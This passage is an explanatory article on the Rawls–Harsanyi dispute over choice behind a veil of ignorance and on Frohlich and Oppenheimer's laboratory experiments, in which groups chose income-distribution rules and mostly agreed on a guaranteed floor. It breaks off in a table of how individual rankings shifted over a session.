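# Laboratory experiments on distributive choice behind a veil of ignorance

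## The veil of ignorance and the two rules drawn from it

Since the 1980s researchers have run experiments in which people choose how to divide income among a group before they know which share will be theirs, a condition philosophers and economists call a veil of ignorance. In the best-known of these studies, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe in *Choosing Justice*, groups discussed several rules for dividing money and tried to agree unanimously on one. Participants learned how the rule affected them only afterwards.

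The idea of choosing a society without knowing one's own position in it predates the experiments. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people choosing this way would pick the society with the highest average utility, a measure of how much people value what they get. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they would instead give priority to whoever ends up worst off. Both thought such a choice has moral authority because it is impartial.

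### Why not knowing can make a choice impartial

People tend to overrate their own claims. The usual remedy is to have an outsider decide, on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. Another is to let the interested party decide, but under conditions where self-interest leads to a fair result.

The standard example is dividing a cake between two children, where one cuts and the other chooses a slice. Even a thoroughly greedy cutter will cut evenly, because the other child will take the bigger slice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer explain that the procedure separates setting up the alternatives from choosing among them. They also point out that it gets complicated with more than two people and assumes a cake of fixed size. When people produce together what they then divide, today's share may affect how hard each of them works tomorrow.

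A veil of ignorance applies the idea to larger problems by hiding from the chooser who will get which share. Someone who may turn out to be either the landlord or the tenant has a selfish reason to care about both.

Cutting a cake differs from choosing behind the veil in one respect, and much of the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi is about that difference. The cake-cutter knows they will get the smaller slice, because the sibling picks first. If a coin toss assigned the slices instead, a cutter who wanted as much cake as possible on average would have no reason to cut evenly, because the expected share would be half the cake however it was cut. An even cut would make sense only for a cutter who disliked the gamble or valued a second helping less than the first. Harsanyi's chooser faces something like the coin toss. Rawls's chooser has no known odds and no sibling picking first, but reasons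 much as if they would get the smallest share.

### Harsanyi's argument from equal chances

Harsanyi first made his argument in a two-page paper in 1953 that used no symbols, and repeated it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The economist William Vickrey had expressed a similar idea in a single paragraph in 1945, according to Mongin (2001), *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. Harsanyi's clearest version is in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a long critical review of Rawls's book.

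The argument starts from a difference between two kinds of preference. A man who favours capitalism because he is a rich capitalist, and would be a minor official at best under socialism, expresses a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either.

Harsanyi makes that ignorance precise. In a society of n people, the chooser assumes a probability of 1/n of taking each person's place, from the best-off to the worst-off. The chooser takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so whether a dormitory should serve a great deal of fish depends on how much the students like fish.

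In the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

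The conclusion follows by arithmetic. Write U₁(x) for the utility of the first person in society x, U₂(x) for that of the second, and so on. Every probability is 1/n, so the expected utility of entering society x from behind the veil is

W(x) = (1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)]

The right-hand side is simply the average utility of the members. An impartial and rational chooser therefore ranks societies by average utility, which is a form of utilitarianism. (Ranking by total utility gives the same order as long as the population stays constant.)

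Utility in this formula measures how much someone values an outcome, judged by the risks they will accept, rather than their income. Harsanyi infers that a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 assigns at least a thousand times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5, although the sum is only two hundred times as large. For most people and most sums, economists assume instead that utility rises more slowly as income grows, so an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If everyone has the same utility function of this kind and the total amount of money is fixed, average utility is highest when incomes are equal. So a participant in an experiment who picks the distribution with the highest average income is following a cruder rule than Harsanyi's.

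Rawls objected that a measure of utility based on gambles reflects people's taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that people accept bad odds because they want the prize very much, and that ethics should take into account how strongly people want things.

Mongin finds other parts of the argument weaker. It goes from impartiality to ignorance and then from ignorance to equal chances, and he thinks neither step is compelling. The second relies on an old and much-criticized principle, associated with Laplace, that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Harsanyi also defended equal chances as an expression of the moral demand to give everyone's interests the same weight, but this assumes equal treatment, and Mongin would rather see whether it can be derived. Adding up different people's utilities also requires a common unit.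 Harsanyi held that the same psychological laws govern everybody's preferences, so that with enough information one could compare them without error. Mongin answers that, without a further assumption, two impartial observers may estimate other people's utilities differently and so arrive at different utilitarian formulas. He concludes that the argument proves something, but well short of utilitarianism.

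### Rawls's original position

Rawls's veil of ignorance is part of what he called the original position, an imaginary meeting at which the parties agree on principles for society's basic institutions. They know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, but not their class, their talents, their idea of a good life or the historical circumstances of their society. They choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. Because they do not know what in particular they will want, Rawls supposes only that they prefer more "primary social goods" to fewer. These are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth.

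Rawls also excludes probabilities from the choice. According to Harsanyi, Rawls agrees that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties used any, but he rejects using probabilities that rest on no empirical evidence, especially for a decision that will bind one's descendants and that one must be able to justify to them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, treats this as a moral disagreement in which the two models rest on different ideals of impartial treatment, and thinks it a mistake to look for an error in decision theory on either side.

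Without probabilities there is no expected utility to calculate. Rawls turned instead to maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. He did not recommend it for general use. *A Theory of Justice* gives three conditions under which it is a sensible rule:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate how likely the outcomes are.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the maximin option secures.
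3. The other options include outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position has all three features. The third is the most intuitively compelling. In some circumstances, a society might maximize average utility by sacrificing the liberties of a minority, and a party to the agreement could turn out to belong to that minority.

Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin concerns a choice between two jobs. The chooser lives in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so anyone who follows maximin must stay in New York however safe flying is. This is a good objection to using maximin for every decision, but it does less damage to Rawls because the case does not meet his conditions for using the rule. The risk of a crash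 is known and tiny, and the chooser cares a great deal about the better job.

Harsanyi's other, deeper objection is that people's choices reveal the probabilities they implicitly assign. Someone who chooses $100 if a certain candidate wins an election over $100 if that candidate loses implicitly gives the candidate at least a one-half chance of winning, and someone who chooses the second bet gives the candidate at most one half. Harsanyi argues that people who use maximin likewise behave as if they were sure, or nearly sure, of ending up worst off, and he sees no justification for that estimate. Rawls's defence has to rest on the second and third conditions, and the second is hard to accept because it is not obvious why people who know nothing about their own aims should care so little about income above a minimum.

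### Maximin and the difference principle

For income and wealth, Rawls's parties adopt the difference principle, which holds that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. If two arrangements are equally good for that group, a stricter version compares how well the second-worst-off group does under each, and so on upwards.

Rawls ranked his principles in a fixed order, with equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle last. Under this ordering, a government may not restrict freedom of conscience to raise the incomes of the poor. Nearly all the experiments concern only income, so they leave out the principles he ranked highest.

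The difference principle and maximin are distinct, though economists often used the word "maximin" for both. Maximin is a rule that one person facing uncertainty can use to compare the outcomes that might happen to them. The difference principle is a standard for judging institutions by the positions of different people, all of whom exist, so a legislature could apply it even if it knew every citizen's exact income. The two are connected in the original position, where a party who reasons by maximin must judge each society as if certain to occupy its lowest place.

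In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a rule for choice and maximin as a criterion for distribution "two very different things" and set out to defend the criterion without the rule. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) conceded that readers had "not unreasonably" taken the difference principle to rest on a strong aversion to uncertainty, and said this would be a very weak argument for it. He instead based the principle on publicity, the requirement that citizens can openly know and accept the principles they live under, and on reciprocity between the better and the worse off. He also compared it with a closer rival, average utility with a guaranteed minimum, which resembles one of the rules offered in the laboratory experiments.

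In another of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, for the sake of a few more months of life. But Rawls wrote the principle for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and it does not follow that a doctor should use it to choose between patients. The example still shows that a utilitarian considers who would gain more, whereas the difference principle gives priority to whoever has less to begin with. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) describes this as a distinction between differences in utility and levels of utility.

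### Two societies compared

Suppose two societies, A and B, each have three people, with incomes measured in thousands of dollars. Suppose also that everyone's utility is the square root of their income, so each extra dollar adds slightly less utility than the one before.

| Society | Incomes | Lowest income | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 36, 49 | 25 | 36.7 | 6.0 |
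| B | 16, 64, 100 | 16 | 60.0 | 7.3 |

Behind the veil, Harsanyi's chooser takes B, where average utility is higher. Someone who reasons by maximin takes A, because the poorest person there has 25, compared with 16 in B. If the two societies have the same liberties and opportunities, the difference principle also favours A.

A third society, with incomes of 1, 81 and 121, shows why utility has to be kept separate from income. It has the highest average income of the three, 67.7, but its average utility is only 7.0, so Harsanyi's chooser still prefers B. The result also depends on the utility curve. If utility were minus one divided by the square of income, so that low incomes reduced the average severely, average utility would be higher in A than in B, and Harsanyi's rule would favour A, as Rawls's does. A choice of A therefore does not by itself show which rule the chooser followed, and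 critics of Rawls have said that maximin amounts to extreme risk aversion.

The two rules differ most when the bad position is rare. Suppose that in one society of a thousand people everyone has 25, while in another 999 people have 100 and one has 24. Maximin selects the first, because its worst-off members have 25 rather than 24. Harsanyi thought it plainly irrational to let such an unlikely misfortune decide the choice. Rawls replied that his principle was not meant for abstract possibilities like these, and that real institutions that greatly enrich the many seldom leave the worst-off group with nothing to gain.

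### Why anyone would test this

Rawls and Harsanyi each used reflection to predict which principle rational people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and they reached different answers. The philosopher R. M. Hare suspected that Rawls's parties make the decisions they do "simply because they are replicas of Rawls himself", with his altruism removed and a veil put on.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer took this as a reason to ask other people. They argue that one thinker cannot reliably imagine how a varied group would weigh one good against another, let alone how its members would persuade each other. A laboratory experiment can involve real people with different backgrounds, real money and real discussion, but it can only hide which payoff participants will receive, not make them forget their class, talents or upbringing. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare this with testing a theory of motion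 without a perfect vacuum, where a good theory's predictions should improve as conditions approach the ideal.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer draw two claims from this. A principle that groups accept unanimously under good approximations of impartiality has some claim to be a valid principle of justice, and a principle that attracts no substantial support should presumably be rejected. They admit that both claims have big loopholes, and whether laboratory choices can count for or against a moral theory at all remains in dispute. But the factual questions can be studied without settling that dispute. Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to know whether groups could agree unanimously, whether different groups would agree on the same principle, and whether that principle would be Rawls's, Harsanyi's or some other.

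## The rule of a guaranteed floor and how it differs from maximin

Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected their participants to choose neither Rawls's principle, which depends only on the worst outcome, nor Harsanyi's, which depends only on the average. They predicted that groups would care about the poorest but would also want to reward people who work hard, so they offered two compromise rules alongside those principles.

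### The four rules

Each participant read a booklet describing four ways to choose among income distributions:

- Maximizing the floor means choosing the distribution whose lowest income is highest.
- Maximizing the average means choosing the distribution with the highest average income, however far apart rich and poor are.
- A floor constraint means naming a minimum income, discarding every distribution in which anyone gets less, and choosing the highest average among the rest.
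- A range constraint means naming the largest acceptable gap between the richest and the poorest, discarding every distribution with a wider gap, and choosing the highest average among the rest.

The two constraints need a dollar figure. The booklet told participants that a choice of either was not well defined until they supplied one.

The pure rules only roughly represent the theories behind them, since they compare incomes and leave out utility and liberty. In the booklet, the Rawlsian rule also came with the explanation that nobody's income could go up unless this raised the income of the people at the bottom. Read literally, that would forbid a change that raised middle-class incomes and left the poorest people's incomes unchanged. Maximizing the floor allows such a change, so the explanation may have made the rule look harsher than it is.

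### The sample table

The booklet illustrated the rules with four distributions of yearly household income. The experimenters later paid participants $1 for every $10,000 of income in the class they drew.

| Income class | Share of population | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
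| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Floor | | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Range | | $20,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 |

The average weights each income by the share of people who receive it. For distribution 1 the sum is

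0.05 × 32,000 + 0.10 × 27,000 + 0.50 × 24,000 + 0.25 × 13,000 + 0.10 × 12,000 = 20,750

Behind the veil, each class's share of the population is also a person's chance of landing in that class, so someone who chooses distribution 1 has a 10% chance of receiving $12,000. Participants saw the shares only in this example. In the later problems they saw each distribution's average but not the size of each class. They therefore knew less than Harsanyi's chooser, who knows the exact odds, and more than Rawls's, who knows nothing about the odds.

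Maximizing the average leads to distribution 1, and maximizing the floor leads to distribution 4. Going from 1 to 4 gives each of the two poorest classes $3,000 more. The middle class, which is half the population, loses $5,000, and the average falls by $2,700.

With a constraint, the result depends on the figure:

| Rule | Figure named | Distribution chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | $12,000 or less | 1 |
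| Floor constraint | above $12,000, up to $14,000 | 3 |
| Floor constraint | above $14,000, up to $15,000 | 4 |
| Range constraint | $20,000 or more | 1 |
| Range constraint | $17,000 to just under $20,000 | 3 |
| Range constraint | $15,000 to just under $17,000 | 2 |
| Range constraint | $6,000 to just under $15,000 | 4 |

A range constraint can lead a group to distribution 2, but a floor constraint never does, because distribution 3 has both a higher floor and a higher average. If a group tightens the permitted gap between the richest and poorest classes from $17,000 to $15,000, it moves from distribution 3 to distribution 2. The poorest class's income drops from $14,000 to $13,000, the average falls, and only the medium-low class gains. A range constraint guarantees the poor no minimum income, so narrowing the gap can leave them with less.

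### One name for many rules

"Floor constraint" refers to a family of rules. In the sample table, a floor of $12,000 or less gives the same result as maximizing the average, and a floor of $15,000 gives the same result as maximin. In any set of distributions, a floor constraint has no effect if the distribution with the highest average already satisfies it, and it becomes maximin when the floor equals the highest minimum on offer. It can differ from both maximin and maximizing the average only if the floor lies between those two levels.

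How demanding a given figure is depends on the alternatives. One of the later problems offered these four distributions:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $20,000 | $23,500 | $26,000 | $19,000 |
| Floor | $12,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 |

Here a $12,000 floor is a compromise between maximizing the average and maximizing the floor. It rules out the two distributions with the highest averages and leads to distribution 1, whereas maximizing the floor would lead to distribution 4. In the sample table, the same $12,000 floor does not affect which distribution is chosen.

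Groups had to set a floor for their joint choice without seeing the alternatives, and the instructions allowed two ways of doing so. A group could name a dollar amount, and if no available distribution reached it, the group would get the one with the highest floor. Or it could ask for a floor a certain number of dollars below the highest attainable one, without knowing the resulting amount. Naming an unattainably high figure therefore amounted to choosing maximin, and naming a very low one to choosing the highest average.

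For this reason, judging how far the groups were from Rawls or from Harsanyi requires knowing the floors they set as well as how many voted for a floor constraint. Floors set by the North American groups averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300, depending on the location. With a floor at that level, a group using the sample table would still have chosen distribution 1.

### Insurance against calamity

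Hare gave the best-known argument for stopping at a floor in his 1973 review of Rawls, in a passage Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote. People insure their houses against fire to rule out the calamity of losing a house and having no money to buy another. Hare thought Rawls's arguments for maximin supported only this kind of insurance.

A guaranteed floor and maximin lead to different choices once nobody faces a calamity. A homeowner pays a modest premium to insure against disaster and spends the rest of their money on other things, rather than paying more and more to make the worst case slightly better. Hare's example was a society rich enough to give even its least advantaged members more than an acceptable standard of living. People there who wanted insurance could accept a small loss for the least advantaged in return for a very large gain for others, a trade that maximin would forbid.

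Another of the problems that participants faced contains almost exactly this case. Two of its four distributions were as follows:

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $17,000 | $30,000 |
| Medium high | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| Medium | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium low | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Low | $13,000 | $12,500 |
| Average | $14,800 | $19,200 |

Maximizing the floor leads to distribution 1, which gives the poorest class $500 more than distribution 2 but gives every other class less. Someone who only wanted insurance against a disastrously low income would choose distribution 2, unless they thought $12,500 was that low and $13,000 was not.

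Hare's point also separates two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. One is the danger of an unacceptable outcome, which is a reason to set a floor that excludes that outcome. The other is that the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum, and only this condition would justify setting the floor as high as possible.

A 1981 model by Roger Howe and John Roemer gave Frohlich and Oppenheimer a further reason to expect people to choose a floor. It treats the choice behind the veil as a game. Once people learn their places, any subgroup can withdraw and hold a new lottery among its members, so an agreement is stable only if no subgroup would want to. If people are extremely averse to risk, nobody wants another draw, so the difference principle is stable. If they are indifferent to risk, everyone below the average income wants to draw again, so no agreement is stable. Frohlich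 and Oppenheimer took this to imply that moderately risk-averse people would agree on a guaranteed floor and leave incomes above it alone.

### Rawls on mixed conceptions

Rawls had already considered and rejected rules like these, which he calls "mixed conceptions" in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999). They keep his first principle, equal basic liberties, but replace all or part of the second. One replaces the difference principle with the principle of average utility, subject to a social minimum. He admits that such views are much harder to argue against than utilitarianism, because they already protect the liberties that utilitarianism might sacrifice.

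Rawls's main objection is that the rule gives no way to decide where to set the minimum or how to adjust it as circumstances change. Its supporters have to pick a figure, and they can defend it only by saying that it seems reasonable. Rawls suspects that some of them may be following the difference principle without knowing it. If the minimum they find reasonable is always the one that does most for the worst off, their judgments will match those of someone who applies the principle deliberately. He doesn't claim that they are following it, since their judgments might fit some other standard equally well.

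An experimenter can partly test this suspicion. Someone who sets a floor of $10,000 when everybody could have $15,000 is not maximizing the floor, even unconsciously, but someone who raises the floor whenever a higher one becomes attainable might be. The experimenter cannot distinguish between them from a single vote for a floor constraint if the voters could not see the alternatives.

Rawls makes the same complaint about rules that trade the average off against inequality. One such rule takes average utility and subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely utilities are spread around the average, and its supporters have to say how large the multiple should be. A range constraint has the same problem, because someone must decide how much distance between rich and poor is too much. The difference principle needs no such number, which Rawls counts in its favour.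 But he does not regard the objection as decisive, since every theory relies on unexplained judgment at some point. His complaint about mixed conceptions is that they may "resort to these judgments too soon".

He also argues that average utility is too vague to be a public standard. People disagree about whether one group's gains outweigh another's losses, and nobody can prove them wrong, so those in strong positions can more easily press unjust claims. It is easier to work out what would help the least favoured. The laboratory rule largely avoids this problem because it averages dollars, which anyone can count. The drawback is that an extra dollar then counts the same whether it goes to someone rich or poor.

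### Restricted utility

Rawls returned to the question in *Justice as Fairness*, where he called the rival view "restricted utility" and treated it as the strongest competitor to his own among views that give utility a prominent role. By then he accepted much of what Hare had said. He wrote that the parties behind the veil would always insist on some insurance and that the only question was how much. Since restricted utility already protects people from the worst outcomes, he no longer used the danger of those outcomes as an argument against it.

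In 1986 Jeremy Waldron proposed an independent way to set the minimum, based on what people need for a decent human life. Rawls later agreed that this was a distinct idea and that the suspicion he had expressed in *A Theory of Justice* was mistaken.

Rawls's new argument depended on reciprocity. If a society of two groups starts from an equal division, both groups have reason to accept inequalities that make both of them better off. Eventually the richer group can gain only if the poorer group loses, and under the difference principle they agree to stop there. Restricted utility lets the society continue until average utility reaches its peak, provided nobody falls below the minimum. In the sample table, moving from distribution 4 to distribution 3 raises the average by $1,800 and the top income by $10,000 but lowers the poorest class's income by $1,000. A $14,000 floor permits this move,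 but Rawls's idea of reciprocity rules it out because the poorest class loses.

Rawls thought restricted utility required too much of the less advantaged, who would have to accept poorer prospects over their whole lives so that people already better off could have still more. He thought they could do this willingly only out of sympathy, which he considered a much weaker motive than the disposition to return benefits.

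Rawls applied a similar test to the level of the minimum, asking whether people at the bottom could go on honouring the agreement. They might become resentful and ready for violent protest, or they might withdraw from public life and stop regarding society's principles as their own. He thought a minimum that covered the needs of a decent life would prevent the resentment but probably not the withdrawal. He offered this psychological claim as a judgment rather than a finding, but without it there is little reason to think that a decent minimum is too low.

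Rawls conceded that the minimum needed for a decent life and the minimum required by the difference principle might be close in practice. He still thought the balance of reasons favoured the difference principle, but called this result "less clear and decisive" than his case against utilitarianism without a floor. He acknowledged that few people expressly endorse the difference principle.

Waldron's standard gives a reason for having a floor and a rough idea of its height, but it does not fully settle the level, because the needs of a decent life depend partly on how rich a society is and people can disagree about what they include. The difference principle avoids choosing a figure, but anyone applying it has to know which policies would raise the lowest incomes most. That is easy to see in a table with four columns but much harder to establish for an economy. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's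 experiments, groups of five who wanted a floor constraint also had to agree on its level.

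## The group experiments of Frohlich and Oppenheimer

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer report on 98 sessions. The participants were students at the University of Manitoba in Canada, Maryland and Florida State in the United States, and Warsaw University in Poland, where Polish colleagues ran the sessions. In the basic version, five students who did not know one another well spent an hour or two learning the four rules, trying them out for small sums and then choosing one together.

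### How a session ran

The students sat at separate desks and read the booklet's short descriptions of the rules. They ranked the four rules and marked how sure they were, on a scale from "very unsure" to "very sure". They then worked through the sample table and took a test, which they had to pass to continue. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, report that people often failed at first but seldom failed again once the experimenters had answered their questions. After the test the students ranked the rules a second time.

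Next, each student made four paid choices alone. For each choice, they picked a rule, which selected one of four income distributions, and then drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned them an income class and listed what they would have earned in that class under the other rules. In the first problem, for example, a student who drew the lowest class earned $1.30 after choosing to maximize the floor, $1.20 after choosing a floor constraint of $12,000, and $0.60 after choosing the highest average. The experimenters wanted students to feel what a rule could cost them before they argued about it. The students then ranked the rules for a third time.

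In the second part the group had to choose a rule together. The experimenters warned the students that the stakes were now much higher and that the distributions might look nothing like the earlier ones. They told them to think of the dollar amounts as yearly family incomes in a democratic society of moderate scarcity. The groups had to talk for at least five minutes, and averaged about 25. Students could propose their own rules, provided that a rule named no particular person and could pick a distribution from any set offered. Discussion ended only when all five agreed, by secret ballot, that they had nothing more to gain from it.

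The group then voted on the rules two at a time, again in secret. A rule won only if all five members preferred it to every other rule on the list. If no rule won, any member could reopen the discussion.

Once a group adopted a rule, the experimenters used it to pick a distribution from a large hidden set and assigned each member to a class at random. If the group gave up, the experimenters picked a distribution at random from the whole set. The group was therefore not fined for failing, and lost only its say over the kind of distribution it would get. The session ended with a questionnaire about the students' background and opinions, and a final ranking.

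### What the groups chose

The experimenters imposed a distributive rule on ten of the 98 groups and asked the other 88 to choose one. Five of the 88 decided by majority, and the other 83 needed unanimity. Seven of the 83 failed to agree. All seven were in Warsaw, where the organisers had inadvertently called the vote after five minutes of discussion and paid and dismissed the students at the first deadlock. Every North American group that needed unanimity reached it.

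Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 63 (78%) chose a floor constraint. Ten chose the highest average, seven chose a range constraint, and one chose the highest floor.

Groups with the same label did not always choose the same rule. Three of the 63 groups combined their floor with a limit on the range. One of the seven range groups set the permitted gap at zero, so that everyone would get the same. Its members reasoned that five people could trust one another in a way that fifty million could not, and they said they would never choose the rule for a larger society.

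The transcripts suggest why the floor constraint was so popular. Members of almost every group worried about people falling below some minimum, because they might go hungry, could not escape poverty without food and education, or might turn to crime. Many also worried that a high floor would discourage work. Participants mostly saw a range constraint as a pointless limit on getting rich. One group chose the highest average after a member insisted on judging society as "some kind of god" looking down on it. Another member went along, saying "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom".

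The students argued about work even though most sessions involved none, so nobody's laziness could shrink the sums on offer. They were evidently talking about the society they knew as well as the lottery in front of them. One objected that maximizing the floor in real life would reduce high earners' incentive to work. Rawls had allowed for this, since the difference principle calls for larger rewards at the top if high earners would otherwise work so much less that the poorest lost out. At least some of the opposition to maximizing the floor was therefore opposition to something closer to equal pay.

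Sixty-one groups set their floor as a dollar figure, ranging from $2,000 to $24,000, with a mean of $12,169 and a median of $12,000. Half of these floors were between $10,000 and $13,000. Eleven groups chose exactly $10,000, roughly the poverty level Frohlich and Oppenheimer had in mind. The Polish floors averaged almost $20,000, which raised the overall mean above the North American averages.

### Changing the stakes and the wording

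Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the procedure to find out whether the result depended on details. No laboratory budget could match the stakes of the choices Rawls and Harsanyi wrote about, which settle a person's whole life, but the experimenters could make the stakes feel larger. In one variant, they lowered the floors and raised the ceilings in the four practice problems, so that the worst class looked worse. In another, they drew on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. They credited each student with $40, wrote the sum on the student's payoff sheet, and said that the group's rule would determine how much each member lost from it. Students could take home the same amounts as before.

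The experimenters expected both changes to draw attention to the worst outcome and so make the highest floor more attractive. A third variant addressed the worry that students were trying to please researchers who kept mentioning justice. Its booklet described committee decisions about "rules" for distributing money and left out the word "justice".

| Version | Groups that chose | Floor constraint | Highest average | Range constraint | Highest floor |
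|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Losses from a $40 credit | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread of incomes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wider spread and losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid work and taxes | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 81 | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The floor constraint was the most common choice in every version, and no group that faced losses or a wider spread chose the highest floor. If anything, losses had the opposite of the expected effect, since five of the 16 groups in the simple loss version chose the highest average, compared with one of the 27 in the basic version. The groups came from different mixes of universities, and a difference noticed afterwards in so few groups may be due to chance. Still, the difference fits badly with the idea that larger perceived stakes would have moved the students towards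 Rawls.

The authors also compared the dollar floors that groups set under different versions, keeping to the same university where they could.

| Comparison | Site | Average floors | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice mentioned or not | Maryland | $12,125 and $12,413 | 4 and 4 |
| Gains or losses | Manitoba | $10,357 and $10,167 | 7 and 6 |
| Ordinary or wider spread | Maryland | $12,125 and $9,770 | 4 and 6 |
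| Losses, ordinary or wider spread | Florida | $10,667 and $10,000 | 3 and 4 |
| Wider spread, gains or losses | Maryland and Florida | $9,770 and $10,000 | 6 and 4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the authors conclude that the version made no significant difference to the floor. But with so few groups, only a very large effect could have been significant. In the third comparison, floors were $2,355 lower with the wider spread, and the gap would have had to be about $3,600, a third of a typical floor, to be significant by the usual test. Comparisons that pooled the universities had more groups and also showed no significant differences. The variants make it unlikely that the general preference for a floor constraint depended on the word "justice" or on how the experimenters presented the money, but they provide much less evidence about whether stakes affect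 how high a floor people want.

### Whether background explains the choices

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the groups' choices have a claim to ethical validity only because they believe the procedure made people reason impartially. They do not think an opinion poll can establish what is just. They say the claim would fail if the students were so alike that their agreement meant nothing, or if their backgrounds explained which rule they chose. It would also fail if the groups' choices were unrelated to their members' preferences, because the procedure itself might then have pushed them towards the result.

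Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared the Polish and North American students, who differed in age, finances, reasons for taking part and attitudes to luck and income, but mostly chose the same rule. All of them were university students, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence that the subjects were varied.

To test the second, they used a statistical model to see whether group members' backgrounds predicted the group's choice, and found no significant effect. But only 18 of the 81 groups chose anything other than a floor constraint, so the model could easily have missed a moderate effect.

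The several hundred individual rankings provide a little more evidence. At the start of a session, students who sympathised with the Republican party gave more support to the highest average, with a correlation of 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an earlier and smaller sample, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* reports that students whose parents paid more of their college costs supported the floor constraint slightly less (a correlation of −0.19), while students who relied more on loans supported it slightly more (0.15). One would expect these patterns if people's real prospects affected their choices despite the veil. But the effects are small. In the larger sample, the best combination of background variables explained about 3% of the variation in initial support for either of the two leading rules, and it explained even less as the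 session went on.

Attitudes to risk explained the students' preferences no better. The questionnaire asked how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning $50, and how much they would accept for one with a one-in-three chance. The 1987 paper reports only one weak correlation between the answers and support for any of the rules. People more willing to take risks were slightly more favourable to maximizing the floor, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of the worst outcome led people to support Rawls's principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that Howe and Roemer had predicted the right rule for the wrong reason, and that the groups were balancing need, entitlement and incentives rather than insuring themselves. Two questions about imaginary lottery tickets are a crude measure of risk aversion, so the result is weaker evidence against an explanation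 based on risk than it might seem.

Members' preferences predicted the group's choice, as the authors had hoped. For instance, the groups that chose the highest average were the only ones whose members had supported that rule more than the floor constraint just before the discussion.

Groups more sympathetic to redistribution set higher floors, both in Poland and in North America. The measure of sympathy was each student's total agreement with four statements, such as that relative equality of wealth is a good thing and that governments should ensure a decent standard of living for the poor. A group's average score on this index explained 44% of the variation in floors, and the index and location together explained 57%.

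The students answered these questions after the discussion and the vote, so the discussion may have influenced their attitudes as well as being influenced by them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer still treat the attitudes as something people brought with them, and do not think this harms their claim. They see the rule as the product of impartial reasoning, and the figure as the result of bargaining between people who weigh need, entitlement and incentives differently. They argue that a reasonably well-off medieval village might also agree on a floor, but that it would be ludicrous to expect one equivalent to $10,000 a year.

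That is a fair point about societies with different incomes, but it works less well for two groups at the same university choosing under the same instructions, one of which might set a floor of $6,000 and the other $14,000. The level of the floor depended substantially on the political opinions of the group's members. The claim to impartiality therefore covers only the view that there should be some floor, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that its level will reflect people's values and circumstances.

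### How individual rankings moved

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also had to show that the sessions did more than record opinions the students already held. They could use the four rankings to check this.

| Rule ranked first | At the start | Before the discussion | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Highest average | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Range constraint | 13% | 10% | 7% |
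| Highest floor | 10% | 7% | 4% |

(The first column covers 414 students and the others 409, because some answers were missing.)

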